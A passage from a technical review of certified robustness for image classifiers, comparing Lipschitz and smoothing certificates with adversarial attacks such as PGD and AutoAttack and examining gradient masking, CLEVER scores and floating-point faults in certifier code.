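The Lipschitz network outperforms the original smoothing method at every radius but trails the best later result by 5 to 13 points. At radii of 0.25 and 0.5, the best result comes from using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. LipNeXt has since narrowed the gap slightly, reaching a CRA of 68.6% at a radius of 72/255 (about 0.28), compared with 66.6% for the network of Hu, Leino and colleagues.

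## Certificates compared with attacks

A correctly classified image without a certificate may be vulnerable, or it may be robust but not proven to be. An attack on the same images finds many of the vulnerable ones, which puts an upper bound on how many robust images the certificate missed.

### What the attacks search for

Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for an adversarial example within a fixed radius ε. It starts at the image or at a random point nearby, and repeatedly takes a short step in the direction that raises the classification loss fastest. In the ℓ2 norm, with $h$ for the loss and α for the step size, each step is

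$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(x+\delta_t)}{\|\nabla h(x+\delta_t)\|_2}\right),$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. In the ℓ∞ norm, the attack moves every input value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign, then clips each total change to ε.

The linear classifier from the derivation of the certified radius has a lead of 10 with gradient (3, 4), so the decision boundary is at distance 2. An attack with radius ε = 2.1 and step size α = 0.5 adds (−0.3, −0.4) at every step. After five steps the perturbation has length 2.5, so the attack shortens it to 2.1. The lead is then 10 − 5 × 2.1 = −0.5, so the prediction changes. With ε = 1.9, the lead never falls below 0.5, and the attack fails because no adversarial example exists within that radius.

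A minimum-distance attack searches for the closest adversarial example, rather than for one within a fixed radius. DeepFool treats the lead $g$ as linear and takes the step $-g\,\nabla g/\|\nabla g\|_2^2$ to the nearest point where this approximation is zero. For the linear classifier, the step is (−1.2, −1.6), which is exactly the shortest step to the decision boundary. On a curved function, DeepFool repeats the step until the prediction changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a penalty on any remaining lead. These attacks return one distance per image, which an evaluator can compare directly with that image's certified radius.

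AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein (2020), combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other a loss based on the correct class's lead divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. The third, FAB, is a minimum-distance attack. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients; it changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. An image counts towards attacked accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

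### Gradient masking

Gradient attacks fail when the gradient gives no information about where the boundary is. On the one-dimensional network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \tfrac12$, the gradient at $x = 3$ is zero, although the boundary is 2.5 away. PGD started there does not move at any radius, and DeepFool would have to divide by zero.

Random starts help in this case. In a ball of radius 2.6, about 12% of starting points lie below 1, where the slope is 1, and PGD reaches the boundary from all of them. At least one of twenty random starts would succeed about 91% of the time. An attack that tried both ends of the interval would succeed at once. In an image with thousands of values, the part of the ball from which PGD succeeds may be too small for random starts to land in.

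Scaling the scores can also make the computed gradient zero. If the predicted class leads by 10, multiplying every score by 100 raises the lead to 1,000 without moving the decision boundary. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then contains the factor $e^{-1000}$, which a computer rounds to zero, so PGD on this loss stops. AutoAttack's second loss avoids this problem because it divides by a difference of scores, which cancels their scale.

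Researchers call such failures gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. Brau and colleagues describe this as a recurring pattern, in which a defence resists known attacks and then fails against stronger or better-tuned ones.

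A certificate does not depend on a search for adversarial examples, so gradient masking cannot make it too large. At $x = 3$, the global certificate for the example network is 0.5 whether or not an attack finds the boundary. Masking can still make a certificate look looser than it is, because it raises the accuracy under attack that evaluators compare the certificate with.

### What a fair comparison requires

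An attack and a certificate are comparable only if they concern the same trained model, norm, radius and test images. The first condition is easy to miss with randomised smoothing because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, compared smoothing certificates for a LiResNet with its accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. They caution that the attack should have targeted the smoothed classifier and that stronger attacks exist, so their attacked accuracy is probably somewhat too high. Part of the gap they plot between attacked and certified accuracy may therefore come from the attack rather than from loose certificates.

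Even at the same radius, a certificate often covers more perturbations than the attack is allowed to use. AutoAttack keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, while a standard Lipschitz certificate also covers perturbations that would give a black pixel a negative value. An image can therefore be robust to every valid perturbation and still lack a certificate because the decision boundary is nearby in a direction that leads outside the valid pixel range.

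Comparing results across different norms causes much larger errors. According to Brau and colleagues, the best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 74%, while the largest LipNeXt has a CRA of 81.7%. The first figure, from Bartoldson and co-workers (2024), is for ℓ∞ perturbations, usually of radius 8/255, and the second is for ℓ2 perturbations of length 36/255. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can be about twelve times as long as that in ℓ2, so these figures do not show that LipNeXt is more robust.

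They do not show the opposite either, because robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ2 radius of 8/255. Comparing the networks would require attacking both at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

### Dividing the gap

The difference between attacked accuracy and CRA has two parts:

$$\text{attacked} - \text{CRA} = \underbrace{(\text{attacked} - \text{true})}_{\text{attack failures}} + \underbrace{(\text{true} - \text{CRA})}_{\text{missing certificates}}.$$

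Neither part can be negative, but we can calculate only their sum from the two measured accuracies. The example network is simple enough that we can find each part separately. Suppose ε is 1.2 and the test inputs are 0.9, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, all of which the network classifies correctly.

| Input | Boundary distance | Certified radius | PGD from the input | Truly robust at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
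| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | succeeds | no |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | fails | no |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | fails | yes |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | fails | yes |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | fails | yes |

The CRA is 0%, the true robust accuracy is 60% and the attacked accuracy is 80%. Of the 80-point gap between the CRA and the attacked accuracy, 60 points come from missing certificates and 20 from the attack's failure on 1.5. Someone who treated the attacked accuracy as the true robust accuracy would attribute all 80 points to missing certificates.

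An exact verifier can determine whether an image is robust, and it needs to run only on images that have neither a certificate nor a successful attack. In this example, those are the last four inputs. Exact verification takes too long for large networks, so most comparisons report the two accuracies without showing how much of the gap comes from loose certificates and how much from attacks that missed an adversarial example.

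Stronger attacks can find vulnerable images that weaker ones missed. An evaluator can add random starts, take more steps or try a method without gradients, and check whether accuracy under attack keeps falling. If it stops falling, the images still classified correctly are more likely to be robust, though this doesn't prove that they are.

### AutoAttack on 1-Lipschitz image classifiers

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, introduced the SLL layer and ran AutoAttack on networks of four sizes, from SLL Small with 41 million parameters to SLL X-Large with 236 million. Each result is an average over three trained networks.

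| Test set and network | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | CRA | AutoAttack accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Small | 36/255 | 71.2% | 62.6% | 68.1% | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Small | 72/255 | 71.2% | 53.8% | 62.5% | 8.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Small | 108/255 | 71.2% | 45.3% | 56.8% | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Small | 1 | 71.2% | 20.4% | 35.0% | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-10, X-Large | 36/255 | 73.3% | 65.8% | 70.3% | 4.5 |
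| CIFAR-10, X-Large | 72/255 | 73.3% | 58.4% | 65.4% | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, X-Large | 108/255 | 73.3% | 51.3% | 60.2% | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10, X-Large | 1 | 73.3% | 27.3% | 39.4% | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Small | 36/255 | 44.9% | 34.7% | 40.7% | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Small | 72/255 | 44.9% | 26.8% | 35.2% | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-100, Small | 108/255 | 44.9% | 20.9% | 30.4% | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, Small | 1 | 44.9% | 8.1% | 17.0% | 8.9 |

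The paper's text reports CIFAR-10 gaps of up to 4.5, 9.6, 14.1 and 21.7 points at the four radii, but these figures do not match its tables. In the tables, SLL Small has the largest gaps, and 4.5 points is the smallest gap at 36/255.

SLL Small classifies 71.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. At a radius of 36/255, it certifies 62.6% of all test images and AutoAttack breaks 3.1%, which leaves 5.5% undecided. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 62.6% and 68.1%. At a radius of 1, AutoAttack breaks 36.2% and 14.6% remain undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 20.4% and 35.0%.

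A wider gap between CRA and attacked accuracy does not imply looser certificates. At radius zero, both equal clean accuracy, so the gap starts at zero. It returns to zero at radii large enough for an attack to succeed on every image. On CIFAR-100, the gap is already slightly smaller at radius 1 than at 108/255.

Comparing the radii at which certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are equal gives a better idea of tightness. SLL Small certifies 62.6% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255 and classifies 62.5% correctly under AutoAttack at 72/255. The largest radius at which 62.6% of the images could be robust is therefore just under 72/255, and the certified radius is at least half of that. On CIFAR-100 the figures at the same radii are 34.7% and 35.2%, so the ratio is again about half.

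The ratio is no worse at larger radii. SLL Small certifies 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255, or 0.42. Linear interpolation between the two nearest AutoAttack results gives the same accuracy under attack at a radius of about 0.73, so the ratio of the two radii is 0.58. This estimate is rough because the curve between the two results may not be straight.

These ratios compare distributions of radii over the test set, and individual images may have much tighter or looser certificates. The ratios are also lower limits, because a stronger attack would reduce the distance in the denominator. For Tsuzuku and colleagues' large-margin network, the image-by-image comparison with DeepFool also corresponds to a ratio of 0.58. This agreement is striking because the networks and attacks differ so much, but two experiments are too few to establish a general rule.

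### A fault that AutoAttack did not expose

Araujo and colleagues published a correction because their original SLL code did not quite produce 1-Lipschitz layers. The layer divides by trainable scales $q_i$, and the code added 0.000001 to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The proof of the Lipschitz bound does not hold with this addition. Hu and colleagues found the problem while preparing their own comparison.

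The corrected SLL Small has almost the same results as before, with a CRA of 45.4% at 108/255. The CRA of SLL X-Large falls from 51.3% to 47.3% at this radius and from 27.3% to 21.5% at a radius of 1. Araujo and colleagues did not repeat AutoAttack on the corrected networks, so SLL Small gives the more reliable comparison, and the gaps for X-Large in the table are probably too small.

AutoAttack accuracy was above the published CRA at every radius, so the comparison did not reveal the fault. An attack exposes a false certificate only by finding an adversarial example inside the certified radius. If a valid certified radius is half the distance to the decision boundary, faulty code could inflate it by up to a factor of two and there would still be no adversarial example inside it. Passing an attack test is therefore weak evidence that the code computing a certificate is correct.

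### Segmentation networks

A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so an attacker can try to change many predictions with one perturbation. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich et al., 2025) builds Lipschitz networks for this task and computes a lower bound on the share of pixels that stay correct under attack.

Certifying every pixel separately would be too pessimistic. If 100 pixels each have a certified radius of 0.05, none has a certificate at ε = 0.1. But the network's Lipschitz constant $L$ limits the change in all the outputs together. Flipping pixel $k$, with certified radius $r_k$, uses at least $L^2r_k^2$ of the squared output change, and the total cannot exceed $L^2\varepsilon^2$. The pixels that an attack flips must therefore satisfy

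$$\sum_k r_k^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

With radii of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, at most $0.01/0.0025 = 4$ pixels can change, and the certified pixel accuracy is 96%. To find the worst case for a real image, the program sorts the pixels by certified radius and counts how many, starting from the smallest, have squared radii that sum to at most ε². Pixels that the network already misclassifies have a radius of zero and add nothing to the sum.

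Massena and colleagues attacked 500 images of cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset with three segmentation attacks and kept the most damaging result for each image. As with the SLL classifiers, the gap between certified and attacked accuracy widened with the radius. They attribute this partly to failures of the attacks and partly to training, because a network suited to small radii is not robust enough for large ones.

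Their other explanation applies even to a perfect attack. The certificate allows any change in the outputs whose length is at most $L\varepsilon$, but the network may be unable to produce most of those changes. Suppose that an image has one input value $x$ and two pixels with leads

$$0.1 + \frac{x}{\sqrt2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 - \frac{x}{\sqrt2}.$$

At $x = 0$ both pixels are correct. Together, the two leads change by exactly the distance that $x$ moves, so their joint Lipschitz constant is 1. Flipping both pixels would require an output change of length $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$, which the certificate cannot rule out at ε = 0.15. But lowering one lead raises the other, so at least one pixel always stays correct. The certified accuracy is therefore 0%, while the true worst-case accuracy is 50%. An image with a million pixels can have many such conflicts, and a larger ε increases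 the number of simultaneous changes that the Lipschitz bound allows but no input produces.

Massena and colleagues also judged the tightness of their bound by applying SegCertify, a randomised smoothing method, to the same Lipschitz network. At ε = 0.1, SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound, and took about 2,000 times as long. SegCertify certifies the smoothed network, which can be more robust than the original, so its higher result does not measure how much robustness the Lipschitz certificate missed.

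Exact verification could measure this, but segmentation networks are usually too large for it. Massena and colleagues note that even the leading verification competition has included only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters.

### Networks without a useful certificate

For networks not designed for certification, the product bound can be valid but prove almost nothing. Delattre and colleagues used gradient ascent to estimate the steepest slope within a distance of 0.15 of CIFAR-10 images, then compared it with the product bound. They tested a LiResNet and an ordinary ResNet-110, each trained with several amounts of Gaussian noise.

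| Network | Standard deviation of training noise | Estimated local constant | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 2.34 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 25 | 3.19 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.71 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-110 | 1 | 3.8 | 1.32 × 10¹¹ |

Without training noise, the LiResNet's product bound is 1.7 times its estimated local constant, while the ResNet-110's product bound is about 100 million times its estimated local constant. With the ResNet's product bound, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only $3 \times 10^{-10}$. The local constants are estimates, but errors in them could hardly account for a factor of 100 million.

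Training with noise reduced the ResNet-110's estimated slope from 235 to 3.8, lower than that of either LiResNet in the table. The product bound did not fall with it, and at the highest noise level it was more than five times as large as without noise. The network became much smoother near the images, but the bound does not reflect this.

An ordinary network usually has little robustness at the standard radii, so a loose certificate misses little. For example, the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues plotted was not robust at 36/255 on the image they chose. For an adversarially trained network, attacks at the usual radius can fail on most images while the product bound certifies none of them. Nearly all of the accuracy under attack is then uncertified, and without a better verifier nobody knows how much of it is true robustness.

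Brau and colleagues explain that adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and this bound can be small even when the worst-case loss is large. The 74% result came from training on 300 million generated images, which strengthened the evidence of robustness from attacks but did not prove it.

### Estimating the boundary distance with CLEVER

Weng and colleagues (2018) designed the CLEVER robustness score for networks without a useful certificate. It replaces the proven local Lipschitz bound in the certified-radius formula with a statistical estimate.

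For each rival class, CLEVER draws many batches of random points from a ball of radius $R$ around the image. At each point it computes the gradient norm of the predicted class's lead over the rival, and it keeps the largest value in each batch. The largest sampled norm is almost always below the true local Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER estimates the constant from the distribution of the batch maxima.

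Extreme value theory describes such maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large batch approximately follows one of three families of distributions, and only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. A network with a finite Lipschitz constant has a limited gradient norm, so CLEVER fits this family:

$$P(Y \le y) = \exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{a-y}{b}\Big)^{c}\right) \quad\text{for } y \le a.$$

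The fitted upper end $a$ estimates the local constant. The score is the lead divided by $a$, capped at $R$, and the smallest score over all rivals is the estimated robustness of the image. If the lead is 10, the largest sampled gradient norm is 4.9, and the fitted upper end is 5, the score is 2, compared with 2.04 using the sample maximum.

Weng and colleagues reported that CLEVER scores agreed with the sizes of the adversarial perturbations found by strong attacks, in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Networks with two defences of the time, defensive distillation and bounded ReLUs, received higher scores than undefended ones. CLEVER also worked on large ImageNet classifiers, for which no exact method was feasible. But agreement with attacks is an ambiguous test, because a fault that distorts the attacks' results can also distort the score.

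An attack can overestimate the distance to the decision boundary when the gradient is uninformative, so security requires a lower bound on that distance. Goodfellow argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that CLEVER only estimates such a bound, and that gradient masking can make the estimate larger than the distance itself.

A steeper version of the example network reproduces the failure. Let

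$$f(x) = k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - k\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac1k\big) - \tfrac12 .$$

The score still rises from −0.5 to 0.5, but now over an interval of width $1/k$. For $k = 1{,}000{,}000$ the boundary is almost exactly at zero, so the distance from $x = 3$ to the boundary is 3. With $R = 5$, CLEVER samples points between −2 and 8, and each has a one in ten million chance of landing on the slope. Half a million samples would probably all have a gradient of zero. The estimated Lipschitz constant is then zero, and the CLEVER score is the cap, 5, although an adversarial example exists at distance 3.

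With the original slope, $k = 1$, a tenth of the samples land on the slope, and CLEVER correctly estimates the constant as 1, giving a score of 0.5, which is a valid lower bound. The method therefore works when steep regions take up a reasonable share of the ball. For the steep network, the product bound is two million, which certifies a correct but tiny radius of 0.00000025.

Weng and co-workers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) with a way to handle a common cause of gradient masking. Some defences transform the image before classifying it, for example by rounding its pixel values, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. They combined CLEVER with a technique from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's attacks. The technique applies the real transformation in the forward pass but uses a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. For rounding, the approximation can be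 the identity function. They demonstrated the combination on a 121-layer ImageNet network and proposed a second score, based on curvature, for twice-differentiable functions.

The reply works when the evaluator knows which step hides the gradient and has a good substitute for it. It does not help with the steep network above, where the flat regions come from ordinary ReLU units and there is no separate step to replace. That network also has a finite Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's defenders cannot dismiss it as a discontinuous function outside the theory. Goodfellow's more general point still holds, because even a well-fitted $a$ can be smaller than the true constant, which would make the score larger than the radius that the true constant certifies.

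Newer sampling methods can also miss the steepest point. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) divides the input region into parts and samples more where earlier gradients were steep or varied widely. In tests on small networks, 50,000 samples gave values close to the exact constants from LipMIP.

On the steep network, adaptive sampling would probably do no better than uniform sampling. The adaptive rule ranks the parts by the largest gradient found so far plus a term proportional to the spread of the samples. When every sampled gradient is zero, both terms are zero in every part, so the rule can't direct the search towards the slope.

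## Whether certificates survive floating-point arithmetic

The theorem behind a certificate assumes exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. In float32, the usual 32-bit format, numbers have 24 significant bits, so one operation can have a relative error of up to $2^{-24}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. A certificate can be false if the program underestimated a layer's spectral norm, if rounding in the certifier made the radius too large, or if the network's computed scores differ from the exact ones.

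### Faults in the GloRo code

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the published code for GloRo. The code estimates layer norms by power iteration, which can return values slightly too small. They found three further faults that could produce false certificates.

The most damaging flaw was in the step that rescales the vector to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the code divides by the vector's length plus $10^{-9}$. For a layer with a single weight of $10^{-5}$, one iteration multiplies the vector by $10^{-10}$. Dividing by $10^{-10} + 10^{-9}$ then gives it a length of about 0.09 instead of 1. The code's estimate of this layer's Lipschitz constant was 6% too small, and smaller weights make the error much larger.

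To exploit this flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. This leaves the network's function and its true product bound essentially unchanged, but the code's estimate of the bound fell so far that it reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the test images that the code had certified. The cause was an incorrect rescaling formula, not rounding or early stopping. The original SLL code had a similar fault.

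Another fault was in how GloRo's code handled ties. The abstention score should consider every class except the predicted one, but the code also left out any class that tied with it. If all the scores are equal, no class is left to compare, and the code certifies the input at any radius even though it lies exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

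The remaining fault was rounding in the certifier. A network with one input $x$ and the two scores $wx$ and $-wx$, where $w \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, changes its prediction at $x = 0$. The square of $w$ is about $10^{-76}$, which float32 rounds to zero, so a norm computed from squared weights is also zero. The GloRo code returned a Lipschitz bound of 0 for this network and certified every input at every radius. Less extreme rounding also matters. Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that Jin and co-workers (2024) found adversarial examples inside the part of a certified radius that rounding had added.

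### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. Their program uses exact fractions and computes upper bounds on the spectral norms by Gram iteration. To keep the fractions short, it truncates the matrix entries to 16 decimal places at each step and adds a bound on the discarded part to the result.

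Computing the norms took 17 minutes for an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 units, and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network with 3,072 inputs. The program computes them once per network and then takes about 8 milliseconds per image.

The verified program gave an MNIST CRA of 95.40% at a radius of 0.3, 0.01 percentage points below the GloRo code's figure. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, or about 36/255, it gave 35.95%, 0.22 points below the GloRo code. Across the three datasets, the GloRo code certified 0.02 to 0.30 points more of the test images, and some of those extra certificates may be correct. Stopping power iteration early therefore did little harm to these normally trained networks. The faults became serious when someone chose the weights or inputs to trigger them.

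The Dafny proof assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers. Tobler and colleagues left that gap open.

### Why a rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant

Suppose a program computes the score $f(x) = x$ in float32 as $(x + 10^6) - 10^6$, and predicts one class when the score is positive and another otherwise. Near one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so the computed score is $x$ rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.0625. This score is 0.0625 at $x = 0.04$ and 0 at $x = 0.03$. The exact score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which certifies a radius of 0.04 at $x = 0.04$, but the computed prediction is different at $x = 0.03$, which is only 0.01 away.

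The computed score jumps as $x$ passes 0.03125, however close the inputs on either side are. Murray concludes that a network running in floating point is not a Lipschitz function. Strictly, a finite Lipschitz constant exists because float32 inputs also have gaps between them, but here it is $2^{24}$, about 17 million.

Jia and Rinard (2021) had shown that rounding can cause complete verifiers to produce false certificates. Lipschitz certificates might have avoided this problem, because their certified radii are usually well below the distance to the decision boundary and that gap could absorb the rounding error. Murray tested this on the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had certified.

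In one search, Murray looked for points that the verified program certifies at some radius even though the computed prediction changes within that radius. The search started from test images, crossed the decision boundary with DeepFool, and bisected the line back towards the image. Murray collected 30 such points for each network and number format.

| Format | Significant bits | Largest relative error of one operation | Radii of the false certificates |
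|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| float32 | 24 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | 11 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

The slack therefore does not make the certificates sound, but in float32 the false certificates have radii far too small to matter. They also occur at points almost on the decision boundary, and most test images are not that close to it.

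Murray's other search checked whether any certified test image was vulnerable at the usual radius of 0.3, 0.25 or 0.141. It ran PGD from each image and considered only perturbed images that an 8-bit file can store. It found no false certificates for the three networks as trained.

Deliberately changing the MNIST network's weights increased its float32 rounding errors by about six orders of magnitude. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer, much as in the example above. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz bound ignores biases.

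| Altered network | Bias | Certificates refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 million | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 370 | 7.9% |

The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem. There may be more false certificates than those counted, because PGD can miss adversarial examples.

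### Bounding the rounding error over the whole ball

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. Let $g$ be the exact lead over a rival class, $\hat g$ the computed lead, and $L$ a Lipschitz bound on $g$. Let $E_{\text{ctr}}$ bound the rounding error of the lead at the input $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ the error at every point within ε of it. Then for any such point $x'$,

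$$\hat g(x') \;\ge\; g(x') - E_{\text{ball}} \;\ge\; g(x) - L\varepsilon - E_{\text{ball}} \;\ge\; \hat g(x) - E_{\text{ctr}} - L\varepsilon - E_{\text{ball}}.$$

The prediction cannot change if the last expression is positive for every rival. In the example, the rounding error is at most 0.03125 at any input, so the two allowances add up to 0.0625. At $x = 0.04$ this total is at least as large as the computed score, so the check certifies nothing. At $x = 0.2$ the computed score is 0.1875, and the check certifies every radius below 0.125. The nearest input where the computed prediction changes is about 0.169 away.

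For a ReLU network, the program works through the layers and tracks two numbers that hold over the whole ball. $r_k$ bounds the length of layer $k$'s exact output, and $D_k$ bounds how far rounding can move that output. They start from $r_0 = \|x\|_2 + \varepsilon$ and $D_0 = 0$, and to a close approximation

$$r_k = \|W_k\|_2\, r_{k-1} + \|b_k\|_2,$$

$$D_k = \|W_k\|_2\, D_{k-1} + (n_k+1)\,u\,\big\||W_k|\big\|_2\,(r_{k-1} + D_{k-1}) + u\,\|b_k\|_2 .$$

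Here $u$ is the largest relative error of one operation, $n_k$ is the number of inputs to each unit, and $|W_k|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The first term of $D_k$ carries forward errors from earlier layers, and the other terms add new ones. The bound uses absolute values because two large products can cancel while their rounding errors remain. Biases now matter because a large one raises $r_k$ and therefore the errors of the next layer. The program also checks at each layer that no number can exceed the largest value the format can store.

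The check rejected every false certificate that Murray's searches had found, and it certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii.

For the spectral norms, Murray runs Gram iteration in float64 instead of exact fractions, bounds the rounding error of each matrix product, and adds that bound before taking the square roots. For the CIFAR-10 network, this takes 19.5 seconds instead of many hours, and the results agree with the exact calculation to within four parts in $10^{11}$.

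Murray verified the theory with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. This is a weakness because the faults in the GloRo code were mostly programming errors. As a partial safeguard, Murray confirmed that the program's real-arithmetic part exactly reproduces the verified certifier's results on the three image networks.

### The cost in certified accuracy

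The table gives the CRA of six float32 networks, with and without the allowance for rounding. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset with 28 features, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters. The last column also uses how far rounding moved the output and how large the activations were, both measured by running the network on each input in float64.

| Network | Radius | CRA ignoring rounding | CRA with the allowance | With float64 measurements |
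|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its CRA, while the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers, loses less than one point. The difference arises mainly because CIFAR-10 images have larger norms relative to the radius. The rounding allowance grows with the norm of the input, while the Lipschitz term $L\varepsilon$ grows with the radius. The average norm is 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 images and 35 times for EMNIST images.

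On CIFAR-10, the average rounding allowance is 1.09 times $L\varepsilon$, equivalent to moving the image by another 0.15. The false certificates that Murray found in float32 had radii of at most 0.000002. The search could have missed worse cases, but the gap is so wide that most of the allowance is probably looseness. Attacks changed 33.4% of all CIFAR-10 predictions, correct and incorrect. When rounding is ignored, 20.5% were neither certified nor successfully attacked. The allowance raises that share to 47.7%, and the float64 measurements bring it back down to 33.6%.

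Increasing the layer width of HIGGS networks from 128 to 1,024 also raised the loss in certified inputs from 0.4 to 5.9 percentage points, although using the measurements reduced it to at most 1.4 points. Running the networks in float64 eliminated the loss on all the models tested.

### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN, another verifier, can also account for the network's rounding. Its GPUPoly component bounds the margin directly by passing linear bounds through the layers. GPUPoly handles ℓ∞ perturbations, so Murray gave it an ℓ∞ box that fits inside the ℓ2 ball, which is easier to certify than the whole ball.

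ERAN's own float32 mode was almost useless on four of the five image networks, so Murray also built a version that calculates in float64 and deliberately underestimates the network's float32 rounding. Its results show roughly the best GPUPoly could do, but they are not valid certificates.

| Network | ERAN ignoring rounding | ERAN with underestimated rounding | ERAN's own float32 mode |
|---|---|---|---|
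| MNIST | 97.1% | 96.7% | 90.5% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.4% | 17.5% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.3% | 3.0% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.5% | 52.1% | 0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.5% | 0.7% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, ERAN certifies more than the Lipschitz method when both ignore rounding, but far less when both include it. GPUPoly widens its bounds at every multiplication, and the widening compounds through the network, whereas Murray's method subtracts a single total for rounding error from the margin. All five networks were trained with GloRo, which favours Lipschitz certificates, so ERAN's lower CRA on some of them does not show that it is weaker in general. ERAN's losses from rounding are more informative because they compare ERAN with itself.

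With the float64 measurements, Murray's program took 5 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor. The modified ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU.

### Billion-parameter networks in 16-bit arithmetic

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, which has only 8 significant bits, so one rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. Their formula for the certified radius assumes exact arithmetic. A radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2, but bfloat16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If the top two scores were in that range, rounding them could change the margin by up to 0.0625, not counting errors from earlier layers.

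Murray's check does not help at this precision. It certified nothing in float16, and the program rejects any network in which $n_k u$ reaches 1. That happens at 2,048 inputs per unit in float16 and at 256 in bfloat16. The ImageNet versions of LipNeXt have 4,096 and 5,792 channels, more than either threshold.

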